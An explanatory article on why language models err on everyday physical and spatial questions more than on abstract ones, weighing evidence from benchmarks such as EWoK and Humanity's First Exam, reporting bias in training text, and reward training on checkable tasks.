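# Why AI systems fail on everyday physical situations more than on abstract discussion, and how to test understanding with that difference

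## What the claim says and where it comes from

Language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. By late 2026 the strongest of them can help to settle famous open problems in mathematics, yet language models still make mistakes on questions about ordinary objects that a child could answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses an established name for this uneven profile, the "Jagged Frontier". A common claim about this unevenness is that these systems fail on everyday physical situations more than on abstract discussion. An everyday physical situation is a case about ordinary objects, places and bodies that an adult can judge without special training. Abstract discussion is talk or reasoning about ideas, principles or formal objects, including essays, proofs and computer code.

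On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge found the proof working with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that the final theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis, and several independent proof checkers had accepted the argument.

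*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) reports replies in which Gemini and DeepSeek advised someone who wanted a clean car to walk to a car wash 50 meters away, which would leave the car at home.

The two cases are a poor comparison, even though they make the claim look obvious. Different models produced them. A mathematician and a model worked on the proof together, using software that rejects any invalid step, while the advice about the car went to the reader unchecked. Being physical is also only one of several ways an errand differs from a theorem about prime numbers.

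### Three contrasts that people run together

One contrast is in content, with objects and bodies on one side and other people's minds, social rules and concepts on the other. Another is between everyday questions and expert ones. A third is whether the system receives the situation as a description in words, a picture, or a set of controls to operate.

To blame physical content for a failure, a researcher has to compare physical questions with ones that are just as everyday but not physical. A standard example from psychology is to predict what a person will expect to find in a mislabeled box they have not opened, which young children learn to do. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the research, reports that GPT-4 struggled with such tasks, and that later models solve many of the standard versions but become unreliable when researchers make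 simple changes to them. It also describes models that contradict their own moral judgments after a slight rewording. Some of the findings it collects are direct evidence against the claim, since models had trouble inferring a rule from a few examples and did worse on abstract or unfamiliar topics than on familiar ones.

Much of that evidence concerns models that are now a year or more old, so it says little about the size of any weakness today. It does show that a mistake about a car is not yet evidence of a specifically physical problem. The same difficulty affects test scores. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 everyday multiple-choice questions, mixes reasoning about space and time with social intelligence and trick questions, so its overall score cannot separate them. (Its makers have since struck out their statement that ordinary people outscore every model on it.)

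Physics is a good subject for comparing everyday and expert understanding, because both concern the physical world. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics, on topics from fluid flow to gravitation. Each has an answer that is easy to verify and hard to guess, and a world expert would need about a day or less to solve a typical one. The researchers gave the problems to five AI agents, meaning language models with software that lets them use tools, such as running code or searching the web. The agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Without web search it solved 46. The researchers first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' own solutions.

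One of the problems describes a fluid flowing over a flat plate, a situation similar to rain on a windshield. The problem statement gives the plate length, the speed of the oncoming fluid, a Reynolds number of 160,000 (a measure of how readily a flow turns turbulent) and the exact height above the plate at which to look. The solver is expected to set up a grid, solve the standard equations of fluid motion on it numerically, and read a length off the result. Somebody has already turned the scene into symbols before the system starts. Chandra and colleagues make a related point about their own field: physicists construct a theory, decide what to ask of it and convert the question into a calculation before they have a problem of the kind in this collection. A person who asks whether a bucket will fit under a low tap has not done any of that work for the listener. Formal physics therefore belongs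 with proofs and code, on the abstract side, even when it describes a physical scene.

The score of 49 needs some care, partly because Chandra and colleagues ran the full set only once per agent in each condition. They call the problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend an existing result. They could not rule out leaks, since some contributors had used AI tools while working out their solutions. Scores fell only slightly without web search, which suggests to them that the models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. No agent solved the remaining problem, which was to find an equation that would generate a given curve and involved some play on the terms of the prompt. They kept it because researchers sometimes face slightly imprecise data and have to bend a rule to make sense of it. One problem is too little evidence to conclude that agents do worse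 when the formal framing is less clean.

What can go wrong depends on how the situation reaches the system. A written description already names the relevant objects, but in a picture the system has to pick them out first. One of Kelly and colleagues' questions is how many coffee mugs in an image have no steam rising from them, and a model could miscount them even if its knowledge of coffee is sound. When the system has to act, timing and consequences matter too. Gault's *These Tech Workers Made ChatGPT Drive a Toyota Corolla* (September 2026) describes a team that had general-purpose language models, with no training for the job, steer a real car around a simple parking lot course. Only one of the four models that tried reached the finish, according to *Впервые нейросети посадили за руль настоящего автомобиля. Доехала только одна* on the Russian technology site Hi-News.ru (2026). The car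 moved very slowly, and a person sat at the wheel in case of trouble.

Song and colleagues make a similar main distinction, separating embodied reasoning, which depends on physical interaction with an environment, from reasoning that needs no such interaction. They divide the second kind into informal judgment and formal manipulation of symbols. A typed question about an errand fits this scheme awkwardly because it is about the physical world but can be answered without interacting with it. How well a system drives around cones is therefore weak evidence of how well it answers typed questions, and vice versa.

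### Moravec's paradox

The suspicion that machines do badly at what people do easily is much older than language models. Its best-known statement is in the 1988 book *Mind Children* by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec wrote that it is "comparatively easy" to get computers to match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, and "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This pattern is now called Moravec's paradox, though other researchers of the 1980s, including Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky, made similar observations.

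Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, because an animal that misjudges a gap or a predator is less likely to leave offspring. These abilities now run without conscious effort, so people do not notice how much the brain is doing. Minsky's version of this point was that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, by Moravec's estimate. It feels hard because the brain has had little time to get good at it, so that feeling is a poor guide to how much computation it needs. An engineer has much more to rebuild to reproduce walking across a cluttered room than to reproduce a chess player's reasoning, and cannot find out how walking works by asking people how they do it.

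The paradox does not directly predict mistakes about errands, though people often cite it as if it did. Moravec was writing about perception and movement, and a typed question calls for neither. A one-year-old has all the skills on Moravec's list but could not answer the typed question. The modern claim requires a further premise, that adults answer everyday physical questions by drawing on the evolutionarily old machinery they use to perceive and move, and that a system without it has no good substitute. That may be true, but it needs its own evidence.

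The engineering has changed too. Moravec's argument concerns the difficulty of reverse-engineering a skill, which developers of language models mostly do not attempt. They train a general system on examples, so what the examples contain may matter more than how long ago the skill evolved. Machines have managed perception and movement when engineers trained them for it. Hi-News.ru contrasts the slow Corolla with Waymo's taxis, which carry passengers without a safety driver and use systems that engineers spent years developing and training specifically for driving.

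### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, the developer runs books, websites and code through the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the coffee into the" and the next word is "cup". A model that gave "cup" a probability of 0.5 gets a penalty of about 0.7, and one that gave it 0.01 gets about 4.6. The training software then changes all the adjustable numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

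The penalty depends only on text, but knowing what people pour coffee into helps to predict sentences about coffee, so a model can learn a good deal about the world. The competing explanations of the gap differ on how much it learns and whether it can use that knowledge.

Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, human raters' preferences between answers, and tasks such as mathematics and programming where software can check the result. Raters can pass their own biases on to the model, as Song and colleagues note. Automatic checking is far easier to arrange for a proof than for advice about moving a sofa.

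When a user asks a question, the model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one, usually with some randomness, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Because of the randomness, the same model can get the same question right once and wrong the next time, so a single screenshot of a blunder or a brilliant reply is weak evidence.

Many current models also write intermediate text before they reply. Reasoning effort is how much of this text a model may produce, and the user or developer can often set it. It matters because every token the model writes becomes input for the tokens after it. With enough intermediate text, a model can list the steps of a plan, find that one of them lacks something, and revise the plan before replying. Chandra and colleagues used the highest setting available for every agent. A casual chat may run on much less, so comparing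 a research calculation at maximum effort with an errand at low effort partly measures the difference in effort.

Many models also accept pictures. In a common design, software cuts the image into small patches, and a trained part of the system turns each patch into a list of numbers in the same format as the model's tokens. The model then processes patches and words together, without a separate inventory of the objects in the scene. If the conversion to numbers loses a faint wisp of steam, later reasoning about mugs can't reliably make up for it. This is one reason to count mistakes in reading images separately from mistakes in text.

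### What "understanding" means in a test

For testing purposes, a system can be said to understand a situation to the extent that its answers change correctly when the facts change. If someone turns a full mug of coffee upside down over a carpet, the carpet gets wet. If the mug has a tight lid, the carpet stays dry. The mug's being blue makes no difference. A system that gives the right answer in all three cases, and in others like them, is responding to the facts. One that gives the first answer every time may only be repeating what people usually say about coffee and carpets. Oral examiners use follow-up questions in much the same way, as Alan Turing pointed out in 1950.

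The definition allows for degrees and also applies to abstract material, so performance on physical and abstract problems can be compared. One problem in *TheoPhysEval* takes a published calculation for a five-dimensional spacetime and asks for the four-dimensional case. With web access, the agents built on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the published formulas, which hold only in five dimensions; the GPT-6 Astra agent got the problem right. On another problem, the agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a relevant paper although the prompt specified different data. These are expert-level mistakes, but they have the same form as a mistake about the mug, because a fact changed and the answer still followed the familiar case.

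Some philosophers require more than this, such as a connection between a system's words and the things they stand for, or a conscious grasp of what the words mean. A system could pass every test of the kind described above without meeting those standards.

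## How large the gap is when it is measured

Measuring the gap requires questions about physical and non-physical matters in the same format, so that little besides the subject differs. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) built such a test, *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, with 4,374 items in 11 domains of basic knowledge. They gave it to 20 openly available models with 1.3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Those models are now far behind the best, so their scores are out of date, but the comparison between domains is still informative.

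### Eleven domains in one format

Each EWoK item combines two short contexts with two statements. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in the first context and right in the second. The first statement places the piano on Ali's right and the second on Ali's left. Since a left turn leaves the piano on the right, each statement fits exactly one context. The two contexts form a minimal pair, which means they differ in a single fact that reverses the right answer. Favoring the statement that is more common in ordinary text doesn't raise a model's score, because each statement is right once and wrong once.

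For the main results, the researchers ran each context through a model and added up the log probabilities it gave to the tokens of each statement, without asking the model any questions. A statement earned half a point if it was more probable after its matching context than after the other one. Suppose a model gives the "right of Ali" statement a log probability of −9.2 after the left turn, which is its matching context, and −9.6 after the right turn. That statement earns half a point. If the "left of Ali" statement gets −8.7 after the left turn and −9.0 after the right turn, it earns nothing, because its matching context is the right turn. The item scores 0.5, which is also the average score for tossing a coin.

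For comparison, 1,262 English speakers in the United States rated how much sense the combinations made on a scale from 1 to 5. They scored 0.95 overall, and the best model, Falcon-40B-Instruct, scored 0.80.

| Domain | Average of 20 models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Social properties | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Material dynamics | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
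| Social relations | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Quantitative properties | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Physical dynamics | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Agent properties | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Physical interactions | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Material properties | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Physical relations | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Spatial relations | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

These models fell short of people by about as much in the physical domains, taken together, as in the others, though their shortfall was larger in spatial relations. Averaged over the six domains about materials, objects and space, the models scored 0.68 and people 0.90. Over the other five, the models scored 0.77 and people 0.99. The shortfall was about 0.22 in both groups, and if quantities count as physical, the two shortfalls differ by only 0.02. The models' scores alone seem to support the common claim, since two of the three social domains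 are at the top of the table and the bottom four are all physical or spatial, but people also did worse on physical items.

The human scores also need careful interpretation. People scored so close to the maximum on the social items that a harder set might have shown a different gap between them and the models. Some of their apparent mistakes came from faulty items, such as one that treated a cooler inside a car as out of sight, although a car has windows. Other mistakes were real, including some spatial ones. For example, a bakery to the north of someone is still to the north after that person turns around, but participants often accepted that it was now to the south.

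Some domains also have longer sentences or rarer words than others, and some items state the concept outright while others leave the reader to infer it. To separate these effects from that of the domain itself, Ivanova and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature of an item changes the odds of a correct answer when the other features stay fixed. They included the domain, the type of contrast between the contexts and between the statements, whether the item tested the concept directly, word frequency and number of words. The regression also allowed for some models being better overall and some items being harder.

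Each domain has a coefficient *b*, which converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*b*)), so a coefficient of 0 means 50%, or chance. Social interactions had a coefficient of 1.91, or about 87%. Spatial relations had 0.41, or 60%, and physical relations, such as which object is bigger, had 0.38. The spatial and physical coefficients did not differ significantly from 0. Sentence length and word frequency had real but very small effects, with coefficients of −0.04 and 0.07. Domain still mattered after these adjustments, so long sentences and rare words cannot account for the differences between domains.

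The regression, however, does not separate physical subjects from social ones. Its highest coefficient, 2.23 or about 90%, is for material dynamics, which includes items on whether someone can fold a piece of fabric or pour a liquid. Agent properties, which includes items on what a person prefers, has a coefficient of 0.58, lower than four of the six domains about materials, objects and space.

A likely reason is that some physical facts are easy to pick up from word associations. "Fabric" and "fold" often occur together, so a model can match them without working anything out. In the piano item, "left" and "right" are about equally associated in every combination, and the answer depends on following the turn. Ivanova and colleagues have some evidence for this explanation. They also scored the items with word2vec, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers learned from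 the words around it. They added up the lists for each whole sentence, which ignores word order. The language models tended to do better where word2vec did better, and people showed no such pattern.

Small differences between the domains deserve little weight. The test has five versions, made by swapping names, objects and places. These swaps should not affect any answer, but the overall scores of two small models, phi-1.5 and phi-2, varied by 0.07 between versions. The physical dynamics domain has only 75 items, and phi-1.5 outscored people on them.

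Accuracy also depended on how the models were asked. It was lower in nearly all cases when Ivanova and colleagues gave the models the same rating task as the people. When equal ratings earned no credit, Llama 3 70B scored 59% and MPT-7B scored 2%, because models often gave every combination the same rating. These models wrote no intermediate text in any condition. A current model that can write out Ali's turn before answering has a much better chance of getting the piano question right.

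### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind published on November 24, 2026, tests newer models on 544 elementary prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same underlying task. In one prompt, the model has to list the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 prompts come with an image and 228 are text only. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 prompts private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers.

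Kelly and colleagues began with widely shared social media posts that showed models making elementary mistakes. They expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts and sorted them into 23 narrow skills. They then wrote new seed questions for each skill. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The five models were current in May and June 2026 and included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A seed also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise and surprising when a model failed it. This gave 321 seeds, which later selection reduced to 136.

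A question was included only if at least one model answered it incorrectly at least once, so the scores don't estimate how often models make mistakes in ordinary use. This requirement is not very demanding, because five models with four tries each make 20 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of error, there would be a 64% chance of at least one error. Many of the questions could therefore be ones that the models of spring 2026 already answered correctly in most attempts.

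Two kinds of score are important here. The first, pass@*k*, is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The second, pass^*k*, is the share that it solves in all *k* attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

With *p* = 0.97 and *k* = 4, pass@4 is 1 − 0.03⁴, which is over 99.9999%, while pass^4 is 0.97⁴, or about 88.5%. A model can therefore solve almost every task at least once in four attempts, yet fail to solve more than one task in ten on all four. Kelly and colleagues apply a stricter version to whole families of prompts, requiring correct answers to all four prompts in all four attempts. The chance of getting all 16 answers right is 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%.

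The top five of the 18 models in the study got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try and 100% on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% of families fully correct. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7% of families fully correct, and the weakest model got 18.6%.

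If Astra's errors were independent, its 97.8% accuracy per answer would give it 16 out of 16 about 70% of the time, far less than the actual 92.4%. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families. A model that always solved 92 families out of 100 and got a quarter of the answers wrong in the other eight would score 98% on a single try and about 92% on family pass^4, almost exactly Astra's scores. Its users would see no mistakes on most elementary tasks and frequent mistakes on a few, which the average score doesn't show. This explains how one person can find a model faultless while another finds it hopeless at something simple.

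The perfect score on family pass@4 suggests that the leading models can solve these tasks, but not consistently. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because repeated attempts also make a lucky guess more likely. If a counting question has four plausible answers, a model that picks among them at random has a 68% chance of being right at least once in four attempts.

The drop from 96–98% to 85.8% comes from scoring the same questions in two ways, so it does not measure a difference between physical and abstract questions. Similar drops occur in quite different work. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which covers AI agents on tests that include airline customer service, reports that pass@*k* and pass^*k* differ substantially for every model. It also reports that over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly.

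Scores on everyday and abstract questions can be compared fairly only if they are based on the same number of attempts. In *TheoPhysEval*, the GPT-6 Astra agent solved 98% of the physics problems on a single try. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on elementary questions, also on a single try, so these figures show almost no gap. The comparison is rough, because the physics agent had tools and was built on an earlier model, and because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that had already caused errors. But it would be a mistake to compare the 98% for research physics with the 85.8% for simple questions, which is not a single-try score.

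A gap between models and people is also hard to find in the single-try scores. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered every final seed correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance on each answer, all 16 would be right only 21% of the time. People's errors are probably concentrated too, so the true figure would be higher. The 85.8% should be compared with how often real people get all 16 answers right under the same conditions, including four rounds of the same questions, rather than with perfect accuracy.

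### Is the weakness physical?

Mistakes in visual perception make up 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded. According to Rojas, misjudged positions, directions or paths in an image account for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for another 23%. Only 58% of the prompts include an image. Even if every other mistake occurred on a text-only prompt, prompts with images would still have produced about twice as many wrong answers per prompt as text-only ones.

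These mistakes may not show a poor understanding of physical situations. To answer the neon sign question, a model has to find the third letter of each word and identify its color. The question doesn't involve objects falling, spilling or fitting through a door, and knowing how neon tubes work would not help. A person with poor eyesight might get it wrong and still give excellent advice about moving furniture.

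Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning before the answer helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. If models mainly failed to think through the consequences of what they saw, extra reasoning should have helped more. This result also fits better with a loss of detail earlier, when the system turns the image into numbers. It gives some reason to expect that extra reasoning will help with typed questions about errands, though few of the prompts are of that kind.

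AI models also struggle with images that don't show everyday content. *VIALS-AA* (2026), from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, gave models 161 tasks on scientific images, three times each, with tools for running code and inspecting the images. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, got all three attempts right on 103 tasks, or 64%. Closer inspection did not reliably help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often per task as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored 60% against 59%. Scientific images demand specialist knowledge as well as accurate sight, so the whole shortfall should not be blamed on perception. Still, the weakness appears with both coffee mugs and scientific images, which suggests that everyday content is not the problem.

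The category in *Humanity's First Exam* closest to the original claim is commonsense and physical reasoning, which covers basic physics, gravity and the fact that objects continue to exist when nobody can see them. It has just 4 of the 136 families. Constraint satisfaction has 13 families, whose prompts give strict instructions, for example about format or what to leave out, so a model has to suppress what it would naturally write. Another 8 families require the model to manipulate symbols by rule while ignoring their meaning, and 3 are simple arithmetic. Kelly and colleagues class these three categories as mathematical or algorithmic. Together they have 24 families, six times as many as commonsense and physical reasoning, so many of the questions that models get wrong and people find easy are abstract.

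The family counts cannot show that physical reasoning in text is now nearly solved or that following instructions is the bigger problem, because they depend on how many questions the researchers tried in each category. Suppose 4 physical questions caused errors and passed the other checks. That would suggest a strength if the researchers had written 100 physical questions, but a serious weakness if they had written 5. The counts do show that, in the spring of 2026, at least one good model could still get elementary questions of several kinds wrong, including abstract ones.

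Four families are also too few for a reliable score. A model with a true rate of only 47% fully correct families would still get all four right about one time in twenty. With 13 families, a model would need a true rate of 79% to have the same chance of a perfect score. A model could get every family in the physical category right and still have a serious weakness there, or miss one and appear to have a weakness that a larger sample would not confirm.

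The size of the gap also depends on which prompts count as physical. Kelly and colleagues wanted each prompt to test a single skill, so they labeled the coffee mug prompt as object counting, even though the scene is physical. The results show a large physical weakness if every prompt with visible objects counts as physical, but only 16 prompts are about how objects behave.

"Spatial" describes the measured weakness better than "physical" does. Spatial relations was the lowest-scoring of the 11 domains in EWoK and the one where models fell furthest behind people. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Rojas reports two groups of visual errors, and the larger consists of errors of position, direction or path. Across the two tests, models did well on what people can fold or pour but made many mistakes on the colors of letters. However, the spatial errors in EWoK came from older models that received only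 words, while those in *Humanity's First Exam* came from images. A system may lose an object's position while converting a picture to numbers, and better image processing would fix that. It wouldn't help with the piano item, which states every position exactly, so the model only has to work out the turn.

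## First explanation: training text leaves out the obvious

A language model learns from what people write, and people seldom write down what everyone already knows. Researchers call this tendency reporting bias. Someone who drops a glass may tell a friend that it broke, but won't add that it fell downwards. People writing a proof or a philosophical essay, by contrast, have to state their premises, because readers may not share them. On this view, models fail more often on everyday physical situations than on abstract discussion because their training text leaves out more of the knowledge that physical situations require.

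In 2013, Gordon and Van Durme illustrated the problem in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* with counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurred 2.84 million times and "breathed" 0.73 million times, or 1.88 million with "inhaled" and "exhaled" included. Later researchers often summarize this as "people murder" being more common in text than "people breathe". "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time", and people's heads were mentioned 400 times as often as their spleens.

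Whether murder or breathing appears more often depends on how mentions are counted. Gordon and Van Durme also used Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims such as "a person may have eyes". It produced the claim about breathing 41,215 times and the one about murder 16,890 times, partly because it discarded mentions of murder that named no victim. Neither method comes close to the real ratio of breaths to murders, since a person takes roughly 20,000 breaths a day.

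Their figures for crashes give a rough idea of how large the distortion can be. In the United States in 2006, there were about 101,000 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes. The web text mentioned motorcycle crashes 269,000 times and plane crashes 604,000 times, or about 2.7 mentions for each motorcycle crash and 7,300 for each plane crash. Judging by mentions alone, someone would conclude that planes crash more than twice as often as motorcycles. The ratios are only approximate because the text covers more than one country and year.

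### Why people leave things out

The usual explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, whose *Logic and Conversation* (1975) treated conversation as a form of cooperation and listed maxims that speakers normally follow. The maxims of quantity are to give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. In Grice's example, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, not two or six. Other maxims are to say only what one believes and has evidence for, to be relevant, and to be clear and brief. Grice had doubts about the rule against saying too much, partly because the maxim of relevance might already cover it, but either maxim would lead writers to leave out the obvious.

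Speakers can leave so much out because listeners can infer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* retells one of his examples, in which a driver mentions being low on gas and someone answers that there is a station around the corner. The answer would be pointless if the station were closed, so the driver infers that it is open. A model trained on this conversation gets the two remarks but not the driver's inference.

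Gordon and Van Durme add that people choose what to mention based on what is interesting, as well as what is new to the listener. People write about a man with one leg or a blue pencil, and rarely about a man with two legs or a yellow pencil. Ordinary facts get into print when people care about them. People write about brown hair more often than red hair, though by a much smaller margin than in the population.

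One of Gordon and Van Durme's hypotheses is that some knowledge is never stated because it is innate or because children learn it by handling things before they can talk. Their examples include the facts that an object can't be in two places at once, that nobody can grab something out of reach, and that people can't walk through walls. Adults have no reason to tell each other these things, but textbooks have to define a prime number because nobody grows up knowing what one is. This is the strongest form of the explanation, because the knowledge missing from text would be the knowledge that an errand requires. Gordon and Van Durme did not measure whether the hypothesis is true.

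### Four things that captions leave out

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) measured omissions in the captions that developers use to train models on pictures. They predicted from Grice's maxims and related work in linguistics that captions would leave out four kinds of information: where things are, how many there are, what is absent, and what happens next. People write "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat left of a dog" because the second would make the cat's position seem more important than it is. They write "a group of cats" because few readers want the exact number. They don't mention that a picture contains no parrots, or that a ball in mid-air will come down.

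To check this, the researchers searched several caption collections for keywords about spatial relations ("on top of", "under", "left of", "right of"), time ("before", "after"), counting (the numbers from two to ten) and negation ("not", "n't"). They then read 100 matching captions for each category in each collection and threw out false matches such as "jeans under $25". In LAION, a collection of about two billion captions from the web, 0.3% of captions contained a spatial keyword. Correcting for false matches lowered the estimate to 0.1%. That estimate covers only the four spatial phrases, so the share for all spatial language must be higher. For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions.

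The researchers also asked people to caption the same 100 photos under different instructions. The table compares the LAION estimates with two of those sets of captions.

| Kind of information | Web captions (LAION) | Ordinary instructions | Instructions that ask for all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 0.1% | 8% | 14% |
| Counting | 1.7% | 23% | 39% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 2% | 52% |
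| Order in time | 0.2% | 2% | 44% |

People can evidently supply this information when asked, so difficulty putting it into words doesn't explain why it is missing. When captions had to be at least 50 words long, people wrote more about positions and numbers but still nothing about negation or time.

Kamath and colleagues then tested models on the four skills. The models trained only on LAION were versions of CLIP, an older design that learns to match pictures with captions. These models had to choose between "on", "under", "left of" and "right of" for a photo of two household objects. The main versions scored 26% to 31% on this task and 12% to 13% on negation, where guessing would give 25% on either. In the negation test, the right caption named something the object was *not*, and the three wrong ones denied things that were true of it. A model that ignores "not" will therefore tend to pick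 a wrong caption.

Even 0.1% of two billion captions is about two million examples, but CLIP gains almost nothing by learning the spatial words in them. Its training only requires it to pick out the right caption for a picture from a batch of others. If just one caption in the batch mentions a cat and a dog, the model can find it without knowing which animal is on the left.

This also helps explain why scale helped so little. The researchers compared 32 versions of CLIP that differed in size, amount of training data and length of training. Larger versions with more training were much better at recognizing objects, but they were no better at spatial relations or time and only very slightly better at negation. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Adding translated captions from other languages lowered scores on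 everything except negation.

The paper's title is too sweeping for newer models. Of the six commercial models in the study, all from 2024, five scored between 91% and 99% on the spatial photos. Their developers don't publish the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether better captions, larger scale or something else made the difference. Negation remained hardest for the six models, which scored between 22% and 65% on it, and negation is a matter of logic that isn't specific to physical situations. Reporting bias should cause trouble wherever people leave things out, not only with physical facts.

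If omission is the cause, putting the information back should help, and the researchers tried this on a small scale for counting. They trained an open model, LLaVA-1.5, on 26,000 more examples from existing data sets. Of these, 39% involved counting, matching the share in people's responses to the researchers' instructions. The model's counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, while a control model trained on equally many examples, few of them about counting, reached 50.7%. The gain over the control supports the explanation, but it is less than four points on a test where people score 100%, so most of the deficit remains.

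All of this concerns captioned pictures, and ordinary prose omits different things. A novel or an assembly manual has plenty of "not", "before" and "under", because the reader has no picture to look at. The caption figures therefore don't carry over to models that learn from text alone.

### Impossible, unlikely or not worth mentioning

The nearest evidence for text concerns a different skill, distinguishing impossible events from rare ones. An event can be missing from text because it never occurs, because it is rare, or because nobody bothers to mention it, and you can't tell which from a count of zero. Impossible events also appear in jokes, fiction and idioms such as "when pigs fly". How often people write about something is therefore a poor guide to whether it is possible.

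People can easily tell which of two unfamiliar actions makes sense. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) cites an older experiment about a camper who has forgotten a pillow and fills an old sweater to use as one. Participants judged filling it with leaves far more sensible than filling it with water, although hardly anyone has read about either.

Michaelov and colleagues tested models with pairs of sentences that differ in one word. In their example, a cure for a disease "was discovered by" a doctor, a patient, a guest, a medication or a stamp. The first three are possible, though only the doctor is typical. A medication or a stamp cannot discover anything, but "medication" fits the topic and "stamp" doesn't. A model passes a pair if it gives the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one. The table shows the results for one model, Llama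 3.1 8B. Each example word in the table stands for a type of word, and each row covers 154 pairs.

| Possible word | Impossible word | Pairs in which the possible sentence was more probable |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor (typical, on topic) | Stamp (off topic) | 100% |
| Patient (unusual, on topic) | Stamp (off topic) | 97% |
| Guest (unusual, off topic) | Stamp (off topic) | 79% |
| Patient (unusual, on topic) | Medication (on topic) | 79% |
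| Guest (unusual, off topic) | Medication (on topic) | 31% |

In the last row, the model scored below chance (50%). Every other model also did on the English sentences, with scores from 17% to 43%, and none scored above 50% on a similar set in Mandarin. None of the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, scored above chance on this comparison at the end of training, although the larger ones improved on the easier comparisons.

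The models were responding largely to whether a word suited the topic. That usually works because most sentences stay on topic, but it fails when the possible event is the more unusual one. An unusual errand may well be such a case. But every impossible sentence had a lifeless thing doing something only a living thing can do, and none involved, for example, a sofa too wide for a door. The models had also been through only the first stage of training, and they wrote no intermediate text. The experiment shows that the probability of a sentence doesn't measure whether the event could happen. A model that gets this comparison wrong might still answer correctly if asked outright whether a medication can discover a cure.

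### Rewards for answers that software can check

A related argument concerns the later training on mathematics and code, where software checks the results. In a review of 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, called this the major new stage of training and wrote that models learn to break problems into steps from it (quoted in Willison, 2025).

In a common version of the method, the model writes several answers to one problem and software marks each as 1 or 0. Training then makes answers with above-average marks more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are right, the average mark is 0.25, so each right answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. A proof checker can produce millions of these marks, but a person would have to judge each piece of advice on getting a sofa up a staircase, or test it by moving the sofa.

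Karpathy concluded that models "spike" in ability near the subjects where this kind of training is possible, according to MarketNews's repost of the same review. In a 2026 talk, he applied the idea to the car wash. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes him marveling that Claude Opus 4.7 can rework a 100,000-line program "and yet tells me to walk to this car wash".

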